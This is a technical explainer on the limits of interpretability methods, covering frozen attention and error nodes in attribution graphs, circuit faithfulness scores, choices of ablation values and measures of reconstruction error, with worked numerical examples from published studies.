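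Dividing by each node's total input removes information about the size of the inputs. A node that receives 0.1 from a feature and 0.1 from an error node gets the same shares as one that receives 100 from each. The scores therefore don't show how much an edit would change a node, or in which direction.

Neither score counts frozen attention as unexplained. Attention patterns are part of the edge weights, so a path that depends on an unexplained attention pattern still counts as a path through features. A graph could score a perfect 1 on both measures without explaining why the model attended to any token.

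### When attention is the main step

An attention head's output is a weighted sum, Σ α_j v_j, where α_j is the attention it pays to token j and v_j is the vector it would copy from there. If an edit changes the weights to α′_j and the vectors to v′_j, the output changes by

Σ α_j (v′_j − v_j) + Σ (α′_j − α_j) v′_j

Freezing attention keeps the effect of changes in the token vectors but drops the effect of changes in the attention weights. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a token whose vector would add 10 to a score, and the other tokens add nothing. The head contributes 9. If an edit lowers that attention to 0.2 without changing the vectors, the true contribution falls to 2, but with frozen attention it stays at 9.

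#### The repeated name

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the first "Sally" to the output. We can see from these edges that the model copied the name from earlier in the text, but not how it found the right word to copy.

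When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", research on small transformers suggests that the model predicts "Sally" using induction heads, which are attention heads that attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Freezing attention patterns removes this step from the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore explains this case less well than older methods did.

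The loss can be less obvious when attention explains only part of the output. Given a prompt with the fictional name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the acronym's first letter, "N", the model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" had almost no influence on this output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended. A reader who relied on the small edge weights would conclude that the word hardly mattered.

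#### The multiple-choice question

In another example, the model correctly answered B to a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph, this answer traces back to features on and just after the letter B in the list of options, but the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

This omission would matter in a safety investigation. If the model had chosen B because of a bias toward the middle option, it could still have copied the letter from the same place, and the graph might look much the same. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features that seem to be active on correct answers. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role, but the researchers could only guess at how the features directed the model's attention.

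### When error nodes hide the main step

A third prompt was a request for malicious software, written with scrambled letters and irregular capitals. The model refused. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the features related to refusal came from.

This failure is easier to notice than the previous two because the missing computation appears in the graph as error nodes and lowers both scores. But the error nodes can still mislead an analyst who edits the remaining features, because they are frozen in the local model and no edit can change them. If most of the input to a refusal feature comes from error nodes, the local model will predict that the refusal survives almost any edit to earlier features, even if the real model would stop refusing.

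Ameisen and colleagues aren't surprised by the result, since the prompt is unlike the text their transcoder normally handles. The average reconstruction error of their largest transcoder for this model was 21.7%, but that average is a poor guide to the error on such an unusual prompt. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards are often unusual in this way, so graphs may leave the most unexplained in cases that safety analysts especially want to understand.

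### Testing a graph with constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by editing features in the original model and seeing whether later features and the output change as predicted. Cross-layer features complicate this because they write to many layers. Subtracting such a feature's contribution from each layer while the model runs could count the same effect twice, since the change at one layer may already cause part of the change at the next.

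They avoid double counting with "constrained patching":

1. They choose a range of layers.
2. They take the MLP outputs recorded on the original prompt and change only the edited feature's contribution to them.
3. They hold the MLP outputs in that range at these values and let later MLP blocks respond.

Suppose feature A in layer 1 excites feature B in layer 2, which excites feature C in layer 3. If the patching range ends at layer 1, the MLP block in layer 2 can respond to the loss of A and pass the effect on to C. If the range ends at layer 2, constrained patching overwrites that response. The indirect effects that the test can detect therefore depend on where the range ends.

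Hanna and colleagues' software uses "iterative patching" by default, which recalculates the features inside the range. This includes more indirect effects, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate as the method repeatedly converts activations into features and back.

#### The correlation of 0.72

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graph, using a range that ended two layers after the feature's own layer. They compared the change in each downstream feature's activation with the ablated feature's influence on it according to the graph. The average rank correlation was 0.72. In a related test, the graph's influence scores predicted an ablation's effect on the output better than direct edges or the feature's activation strength did.

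So the graphs contain real information about the original model. But the 0.72 figure is weaker evidence for the freezing assumptions than it appears, because Ameisen and colleagues also froze the original model's attention patterns during their perturbation experiments. If an ablation would normally have redirected attention, both the graph and the test would miss that effect, so the test couldn't reveal the graph's omission.

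Some of the agreement is also nearly automatic. If the graph shows that A contributes 3 to B's input, removing A lowers that input by 3, as long as nothing between them can change in response. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments will almost certainly confirm direct edges, and are certain to when the range ends at the target feature's layer. The test is more informative about later effects, such as whether C falls after B does.

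A rank correlation also leaves out the size of the effects. If every true effect were a third of the predicted one, the correlation would still be perfect. Self-repair can produce errors this large, as in the experiment by Gong and colleagues where freezing the backup heads tripled the apparent effect. The test also doesn't check the signs of effects, because the graph's influence scores are unsigned.

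The more detailed case studies do check the direction of effects, but coarsely. Ameisen and colleagues usually edit several related features together, often set them to the negative of their original values, and report the range of layers with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to test whether a proposed mechanism exists, but it gives a poor estimate of how much the mechanism contributes to the answer on the unedited prompt.

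#### Comparing whole activations

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same small changes to the local model and the original, and compared the resulting changes in later layers' activations. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. As usually defined, this error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for predicting no change.

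If a predicted change has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true change, its error is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever its length. An error of 0.4 is close to that minimum, which suggests that one layer later, the local model gets the size of the change about right and the error comes mainly from its direction.

Over later layers, the direction gradually becomes less accurate, but the size can become drastically wrong, more so with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the frozen rescaling denominators can't shrink a growing change. They also froze attention in both models, so the comparison doesn't measure the additional error from freezing attention.

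Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but were no better at predicting how activations respond to a change, and there were signs that they were slightly worse. A smaller error term on the original prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate causal model.

The local model responded correctly enough for many case studies to work. One reason may be that the output in these experiments comes from the original model, as Šekrst and Geld note in discussing a state-capitals example. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced its "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento". The original model would probably not have given this answer if the graph had been wrong about the Texas step. This supports the claim that the state is an intermediate step, but it doesn't show that every other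 part of the graph is accurate.

### Explaining the attention patterns

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, tried to fill in the missing attention step. A head decides how much one token attends to another by computing a score from the activations at both positions:

score = qᵀ W k

Here q is the activation at the attending token (the query), k is the activation at the token it might attend to (the key), and W is a matrix of learned weights. Kamath and colleagues split q and k into SAE features and error terms, then multiply out the product. Each resulting term describes how one part of the query interacts with one part of the key.

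The error terms enter this calculation twice, once in the query and once in the key. Suppose W = 1 and the query and key are single numbers. The query is 3 from features plus 1 from error, and the key is 2 from features plus 1 from error, so the score is 4 × 3 = 12. The product of the feature parts is only 3 × 2 = 6, so half the score involves an error term, even though features make up three quarters of the query and two thirds of the key. An SAE that reconstructs each position fairly well can therefore explain much less of the attention between positions than of the activations at each one.

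In the repeated-name example, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to names in general and heads that attend to the names of aunts and uncles. They then scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only where these features affect the chosen heads' attention scores. When they made the scaling negative enough, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. With frozen attention, the predicted effect of this edit would be exactly zero, because the edit acts only on attention.

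They had to edit roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to produce this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, later heads start attending to it. When they froze the attention of the unedited heads, they got the same effect by editing fewer than half as many heads. This is direct evidence, although from one prompt, that attention patterns respond to edits and that freezing them makes a small group of heads appear more important than it is.

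For the multiple-choice question, they found heads that tend to attend to correct answers, more strongly when the text calls for a choice between options. Suppressing the "correct answer" features at option B and adding them at another option changed the model's answer. This result supports the mechanism that Ameisen and colleagues could only propose.

For this method, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream, because dictionaries that replace attention blocks or their outputs accumulated more error, and error nodes then dominated the graphs. But with SAEs, the effect of one feature on another through an MLP block is no longer linear, so the edges may hold only very close to the original prompt. They also explain each token's attention score separately, although a token can gain attention either because its own score rises or because the scores of other tokens fall.

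*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts, and finds that attention is high when query and key features line up within them.

### A dictionary with no error can still be wrong

A transcoder that replaces an MLP block can predict the right output for the wrong reason, and explaining attention doesn't solve this separate problem. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrated this with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. When trained on varied data, a transcoder learned to treat each number separately, as the network does.

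Olah then repeated one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), many times in the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that recognized this input as a whole and produced the correct output in one step. The original network has no such feature. Training favors memorization here because it favors using few features, and one memorized feature can replace three separate ones.

We can use a simplified version to see what this does to a frozen error term. Suppose the only active feature has a coefficient equal to the sum of the first three numbers minus 2, or zero if that is negative, and it writes its coefficient to all three outputs:

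| First three inputs | True output | Transcoder's output | True error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |

On the memorized input, the error term is zero, so error nodes contribute nothing to the graph and the completeness score is perfect. But lowering the first input changes only the first output of the real network, while the local model predicts that all three outputs will fall. To match the real network, the error term would have to change from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0.5), but the local model keeps it at zero.

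Olah's partial solution is to train the transcoder to match the MLP block's derivatives as well as its outputs. In the example, the transcoder's second output responds to the first input but the true network's doesn't, so this training would penalize the memorized feature. The training removed that feature in Olah's experiment, though some of the remaining features were slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and expects that matching the derivatives perfectly would be undesirable in real models, because overlapping features also affect the derivatives.

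Cross-layer transcoders can also be wrong because a feature in an early layer can write directly to much later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied a small model that computes logical functions through known steps. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same result. An analyst would then see an early feature acting directly on the output, and would wrongly expect that editing the middle step would leave the output unchanged.

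Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case in a real model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer transcoders showed a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed repeated Copenhagen features into layer 1, which hid this interaction. The shorter graph is easier to read and gets a higher replacement score, but if the original model uses the longer chain, the graph describes a different mechanism from the one the model uses.

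### Testing predictions in the unmodified model

*DifFRACT* (June 2026) comes closer to the test that frozen attention requires. It builds graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that processes text and image tokens together. It then ablates features in the original model with nothing frozen, so attention patterns, denominators and later MLP outputs can all respond.

Each graph explains one target feature on one prompt, at one step as the model turns noise into an image. For each of 86 targets, the researchers took the 30 most influential features in the graph and ablated them one at a time, measuring how much the input to each of the other 29 changed. This gave 870 pairs per graph. They then compared the changes with the graph's influence scores.

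| | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of graphs | 51 | 35 |
| Share of the target's input from features | 46% | 84% |
| Share from error nodes | 30% | 3.5% |
| Average rank correlation with real effects | 0.68 | 0.55 |

These shares are signed, so contributions in opposite directions can cancel. The remainder comes from input tokens and from contributions the method dropped. The error nodes also include the combined effect of features that the search found but did not trace further because it had reached its limit.

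The text graphs explained 84% of their input, leaving much less in error nodes than the image graphs, which explained 46%, yet they ranked the real effects of ablations less accurately. *DifFRACT* attributes this to scatter among pairs with weak or moderate influence. The text graphs did no better on the ordinary correlation, which depends more on the strongest effects and was 0.74 for text targets and 0.77 for image targets.

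The results show that graphs built with frozen attention can predict a useful amount about how a model behaves when its attention is free to respond. But rank correlations for single graphs vary widely around the average, from 0.32 to 0.90. The targets came from the researchers' own case studies, so they aren't a random sample. Because the test covers only influential features that the transcoders found, it provides little evidence about computation in the error nodes.

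The correlation of 0.68 is close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues measured with attention frozen, but we can't attribute the difference of 0.04 to freezing, because the two tests use different kinds of model, dictionary and ablation. To measure the effect of freezing attention, researchers would have to run each ablation in the same model with and without frozen attention. Doing the same with the error terms would show whether freezing them or freezing attention causes more of the mistakes in a particular graph.

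## Do mean and resampled replacement values change which circuit looks right?

A circuit test removes the frozen values that let an attribution graph match the model exactly. The analyst runs the circuit's components normally, replaces everything else with values that carry little or no information about the prompt, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Whether the circuit passes can depend on which replacement values the analyst chooses.

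### The faithfulness score

Marks and colleagues score a circuit C with the formula

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the metric for the full model, m(C) is the metric after replacing everything outside the circuit, and m(∅) is the metric after replacing everything. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 points in the full model, 3 in the circuit alone, and 1 in the fully ablated model. Then F = (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.67.

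This is the scale from the Gemma-2 2B experiments, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the fully ablated one. The score can fall below 0, and it can exceed 1 because the ablation may remove components that work against the right answer. Some researchers leave out m(∅) and divide m(C) by m(M), which gives 0.75 in this example. Both versions are called faithfulness.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adds the reverse test, which ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. If the circuit contains everything needed for the task, F should be close to 0. The paper calls this measure completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph.

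### The circuit for indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses on prompts like the earlier one about Mary and John, where the right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the full model scored the correct name an average of 3.56 points above the other name, and scored it higher 99.3% of the time.

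Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this signal to stop later heads from attending to "John", and those later heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes heads that lower the correct name's score, as well as the backup heads that Gong and colleagues later studied.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads outside it with averages. They rejected zero ablation because later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and because it gave noisy results. They took the averages from prompts with three unrelated names. The task's own prompts all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved that information, which helps with the task. They averaged separately for each sentence template so that the replacement values kept the sentence's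 grammar.

The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's score difference, or about 3.1 points, under the version of the formula without m(∅). This figure is weaker evidence about the attention heads than it seems, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP block running rather than replacing it, even though those blocks are part of the unexplained remainder. When they removed all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

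### Rescoring the same circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept this circuit and varied the test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace all connections outside the circuit, instead of all heads outside it | Substantially higher |
| Use values from single three-name prompts, instead of averages | Lower |
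| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher with each increase |
| Ablate at every token position, instead of following the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average, instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than when the correct name comes first |

The first row compares ablating nodes (whole components) with ablating edges (the connections between them). Suppose a head in the circuit sends its output to ten later heads, and the circuit includes only two of those connections. In a node test, all ten heads receive the real output, while in an edge test only the two heads with included connections receive it.

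Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so an edge test at those positions fits their hypothesis best. With mean ablation, that test gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit did the task better than the full model. The connections the test removed must therefore have been lowering the correct name's score on balance, so the circuit leaves out something the model does.

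The effects of resampling and of the number of reference prompts probably have the same cause. An average over one prompt is a resampled value, and it carries that prompt's names into the run. Averaging over more prompts reduces the influence of each prompt's names. Wang and colleagues used about seven prompts per template, so a larger reference set would probably have raised their score. Miller and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between averages and resampled values when they ablated nodes, but not when they ablated edges.

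They found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits. One of them, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy is about 33%, the same as guessing. With resampling it is 0%, because the replacement values always come from an athlete in a different sport and push the model towards that sport. The circuit also scores 0% with resampling. The replacement values can therefore change m(∅) as well as m(C). This result doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they were only trying to locate where the model recalls the fact.

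#### Two correct circuits for one program

Miller and colleagues argue that none of these tests is the single right one. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each token's position to an attention head. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling replaces them with identical values and the connection looks unnecessary. The same connection looks essential under zero ablation, because that removes the position information.

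Earlier researchers defined the correct circuit for this program by zero ablation, then tested three automatic search methods that used or approximated resampling. The methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit by resampling and adapted two of the methods to search over edges, all three recovered it perfectly. Niels and Iván make the same point about any part of a model whose output is constant and nonzero throughout a task.

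Each circuit correctly answers a different question. The connection belongs in the circuit if finding the positions counts as part of the task, but not if the analyst takes the positions as given.

#### Evidence from newer models

Replacement values seem to matter more when a test overwrites more of the model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested its circuits with values from corrupted prompts, then with mean ablation. On a task about Python docstrings, its circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00 under mean ablation, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The circuits that stayed accurate when the method changed generally kept most of the model's connections.

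By contrast, the choice of replacement value made no difference in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which ablated selected attention heads and left the rest of the model running. The model had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra one made it give the ordinary sum every time, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value matched to the prompt.

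The choice of replacement value can also create or remove a finding. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from different bands of inputs. With resampling, circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on the band they came from in every model. With mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model. With zero ablation, it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled values and not from real specialization. The evidence from mean ablation is weaker than that from zero ablation, because in the larger models the core shared by all the circuits had almost zero accuracy under mean ablation.

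### The case for resampling

In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing* argued that analysts should always resample. It came from Redwood Research, the AI safety organization where Wang and colleagues had studied the name-completion circuit. The argument is that when researchers say a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its output carries no relevant information about the particular input, although the model may depend on that output staying within its normal range. They rarely mean that the model ignores the output completely, since inserting enormous numbers there would break almost any model.

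An activation from another input chosen at random fits this claim well because it has all the usual properties of the component's output but no connection to the current prompt. Zero and mean ablation can create unnatural states that may affect performance unpredictably, and both also remove the component's natural variation.

To see why variation matters, suppose a circuit predicts a number and the rest of the model adds +1 or −1 to its output, equally often. The rest of the model then contributes 0 on average. The table gives the average squared error of the final prediction in two cases.

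| What the rest of the model does | Full model | Mean ablation | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds random noise to a correct answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrects an error of the same size in the circuit's answer | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the first case, the rest of the model carries no useful information. Resampling leaves performance unchanged, as it should, but mean ablation removes the noise and makes the circuit look better than the full model. In the second case, both methods correctly show that the circuit is incomplete, but resampling doubles the error because it often inserts a correction in the wrong direction.

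These results also depend on the metric. If we measure the distance from the full model's output instead of from the right answer, the errors are 0, 1 and 2 in both cases, and mean ablation no longer makes the circuit look better than it is.

#### Testing what the components do

Causal scrubbing also replaces activations inside the circuit. Suppose an analyst claims that a component checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass that check, so swapping the component's activation between them should leave performance unchanged. The method simultaneously makes every swap that the hypothesis allows. An ordinary circuit test checks only whether the chosen components are sufficient, but causal scrubbing also checks the analyst's explanation of what each one does.

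Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. On a scale where 100% is the model's own performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels, two partial versions of the explanation scored 88% and 84%, and the full version scored 72%. A more specific explanation allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. The explanation included a formula for part of one attention head's output. The researchers replaced the formula's error with its error on another input, so they tested the error term instead of holding it fixed.

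In a two-layer language model, the standard account of induction heads recovered only 35% of performance. Allowing information to flow along several more routes raised this to 86%.

A high score still doesn't prove that an explanation is right. Redwood points out that some components suppress a shortcut on inputs where it would give the wrong answer. If the test data include only inputs where the shortcut works, ignoring those components can raise the score and hide the omission. Two features that always occur together in the data are also impossible to tell apart. One of the researchers later commented that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret these percentages, but that they still thought the scores were too low to assume the explanations were basically correct.

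### The defense of mean ablation

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI defended mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss. They fixed every other node at its average over the training data. This is a harsher test than Wang and colleagues' three-name average, because an average over general code doesn't indicate that the model is about to close a string, so the circuit has to supply that information.

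The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task. So the circuits were sufficient for the tasks at the chosen replacement values, and necessary in the full models.

The second test matters because the wrong components can pass the first. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) used zero ablation to compare sets of attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In several languages, the model kept more accuracy when the researchers zeroed every head outside a comparison set than when they zeroed every head outside the proposed circuit. But removing the comparison set from the full model did much less damage than removing the circuit.

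Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are "by no means maximally faithful" and don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. In early experiments, they found it much harder to get good results when they drew replacement values at random from the training data. They give three reasons for thinking that mean ablation is still acceptable:

- Unusual replacement values matter only if the circuit depends on the nodes it leaves out, and then they should hurt performance much more often than help it.
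- Unpredictable effects add noise, but are unlikely to make circuits look better than they are.
- Ablating the circuit itself gives some protection against missing a part of the model whose variation matters.

The first two reasons are weaker when a search algorithm chooses the circuit. A search that tries many circuits will tend to keep the ones that unusual values happen to help, even if those values help only occasionally. Gao and colleagues also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's final scores to reduce its loss, and say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. Part of a circuit's performance may therefore come from an adjustment that isn't in the original model.

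The paper's best evidence comes from running the full, unablated model, so it doesn't depend on replacement values. One circuit averages a signal from opening brackets over the whole text to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did make this mistake on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

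#### Why a matched prompt can be too easy

Gao and colleagues also criticize replacing activations with values from a matched prompt. In one of their tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them leaves the name intact, and a circuit could score well without the part that copies the name to the end of the text. They found it easier to get good scores with this method, but the circuits were less satisfying.

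This isn't an objection to Redwood's method, which draws the replacement from a random input and so preserves only what is common to the whole dataset.

### Choosing the constant that does least damage

If circuits do worse with resampled values than with means, either the means are hiding a failure or the resampled values are causing one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two kinds of damage that replacing a component's value can do. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information, like the wrong-direction correction in the earlier example.

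To reduce spoofing, the method replaces a component with the constant a* that brings the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, on average over the task:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[loss(model with the component set to a, original model)]

Researchers find this constant by training, starting from the mean. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. Resampling, for instance, does the average damage of many constants, which can't be less than the damage of the best one. The optimal constant also carries no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from other such replacements must come from spoofing.

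The table compares the methods on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Damage is the KL divergence from the original predictions. The last column compares circuits of 1,000 connections, each found by a search that used the corresponding method.

| Method | Damage from optimal ablation, as a share of this method's damage (median component) | The same share for circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11% | Not compared |
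| Mean ablation | 33% | 38% |
| Resampling from random prompts | 18% | 12% |
| Values from a matched prompt | 89% | 68% |

For a typical component, spoofing therefore accounts for two thirds of the apparent damage from mean ablation and more than four fifths of that from resampling. A component can look important mainly because its replacement value passes misleading information to the rest of the model.

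The ablation method also changes how good a hand-built circuit looks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as Wang and colleagues' hand-built one does 29% less damage. Under the other methods, automatic searches found smaller circuits that did 84 to 85% less damage. The paper takes this as evidence for optimal ablation, on the grounds that people who studied the model closely had probably found the important components. This argument is reasonable but somewhat circular, because circuit tests are supposed to check whether those people were right.

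Optimal ablation can also overstate how well a circuit works. When testing a small circuit, it trains constants for a large part of the model at once to make the circuit succeed. These constants can't carry information about a particular prompt, but they can shift the circuit into a state in which it works better than it does in the original model. A good score therefore shows that the circuit can do the task when the rest of the model is held constant at some set of values, but not that the model normally works that way.

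### What an average score can hide

Even with the replacement values settled, a good average can conceal many failures. Suppose m(∅) is 0 and we test a circuit on three prompts:

| Prompt | Full model, m(M) | Circuit, m(C) | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 |

The average of the three scores is 2.67, although the circuit fails completely on one of the two prompts where the model has a clear preference. The third prompt dominates the average because its denominator is close to zero. Dividing the average of m(C) by the average of m(M) gives a more sensible 0.56, but the circuit doesn't score near 0.56 on any prompt.

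This problem arose in the experiments that removed error terms and restored features in Gemma-2 2B. A subject-verb agreement circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.833 over 50,538 prompts. Many individual scores fell far outside the range from 0 to 1, mostly on prompts where the full model's metric was between −1 and 1. The fully ablated model's metric was in the same range, so the denominator of the faithfulness score was often tiny.

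This is why their restoration experiment used only the 16,433 prompts where the full model's metric was above 4. On these prompts the circuit's average score fell to 0.526, and the scores formed two clusters, because the circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. Some of the fall may come from the change in prompts, since the filter removed two thirds of the data and not just the extreme scores. But near-zero denominators can't explain the two clusters, because the denominator is large on these prompts.

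The name-completion circuit has the same problem. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even among more typical prompts, the middle half of scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. They recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average. A circuit that scores far too high on some prompts and far too low on others can average near 100% without describing what the model does on either group.

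### Matching the replacement to the claim

Miller and colleagues recommend deciding what the circuit is supposed to do before choosing a test. If the claim covers how GPT-2 comes to output a name at all, they suggest zero ablation. If it covers only which name the model outputs, they suggest mean ablation over prompts that also call for a name. For the broader claim, mean ablation over general text is probably better than zero ablation, because it also removes task-specific information but is less likely to disrupt the model for unrelated reasons.

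| Claim | Suitable replacement |
|---|---|
| Given the format of the task, these components choose the answer | Averages over prompts with the same format but without the information that determines the answer |
| These components also recognize the task | Averages over general text |
| The other components carry no relevant information about the input | Values from random inputs in the dataset |
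| These components carry the difference between two particular prompts | Values from the matched prompt |
| The model could do the task with the other components held constant | The optimal constants |

Repeating a test with a second kind of replacement value takes little extra work and helps check the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ran its main experiments with zero ablation, then repeated them with averages.

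A disagreement between two tests can also help locate what a circuit is missing. If the name-completion circuit passed with averages over three-name prompts but failed with averages over general text, it would probably be relying on something outside the circuit that is the same in every three-name prompt, such as a signal that the next word should be a name. If it passed with averages but failed with random values, the other components might be carrying information that it needs, or the random values might be adding misleading signals. Optimal constants can't distinguish these two explanations, because they remove both the information and most of the misleading signals. The analyst would have to restore the other components' real values a few at a time and see which ones correct the answer.

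## How large is the remainder, and how much could it change the conclusion?

The less a dictionary or circuit leaves out, the safer it should be to rely on. But researchers measure what is left out in several ways, and the same dictionary can look nearly complete by one measure and poor by another. An analyst also needs to know how much the unexplained part could change the metric, which most measures of size don't show.

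### Measuring the error term

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that does no better than always guessing the mean. A worse reconstruction scores above 1.

FVU is a ratio of squared lengths, so its square root gives the ratio of the lengths themselves. If a dictionary explains 85% of the variance (an FVU of 0.15), its error vector is about √0.15 = 39% as long as the centred activation (the activation minus its mean).

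Some papers divide the squared error by the activation's full squared length, without first subtracting the mean activation, which can make the error look much smaller. Suppose the mean activation has length 10, individual activations typically differ from it by a perpendicular vector of length 1, and the squared error is 0.15. The FVU is 0.15 / 1 = 0.15, but dividing by the full squared length of 101 gives about 0.0015.

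FVU is also an average over tokens. If it is 0.10 on 95% of tokens and 1.1 on the other 5%, the overall FVU is 0.15, even though the dictionary does worse than guessing the mean on that 5%. Omitting a rare feature barely changes FVU. If a feature is present on one token in 10,000 and, when present, is as long as a typical centred activation, omitting it entirely raises FVU by only about 0.0001. A low FVU therefore can't rule out that the dictionary omits a rare feature that represents something dangerous.

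### Measuring the damage to the output

Other measures put the reconstruction in place of the activation, run the rest of the model, and look at the predictions.

| Measure | What the analyst computes |
|---|---|
| Loss increase | The rise in the model's average prediction loss |
| KL divergence | How far the probabilities of the next token move from the original ones |
| Top-token agreement | How often the most likely next token stays the same |
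| Loss recovered | The share of the damage from zeroing the activation that the reconstruction avoids |
| Compute-equivalent loss | The share of the original training compute that would produce a model with the same loss |

Top-token agreement and KL divergence can disagree even on a single prediction. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the top token changes but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If they change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40, the top token stays the same but the KL divergence is 0.46.

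*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) shows that two measures of the same remainder can disagree widely. It reports on an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's residual stream at a layer five sixths of the way through the model. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

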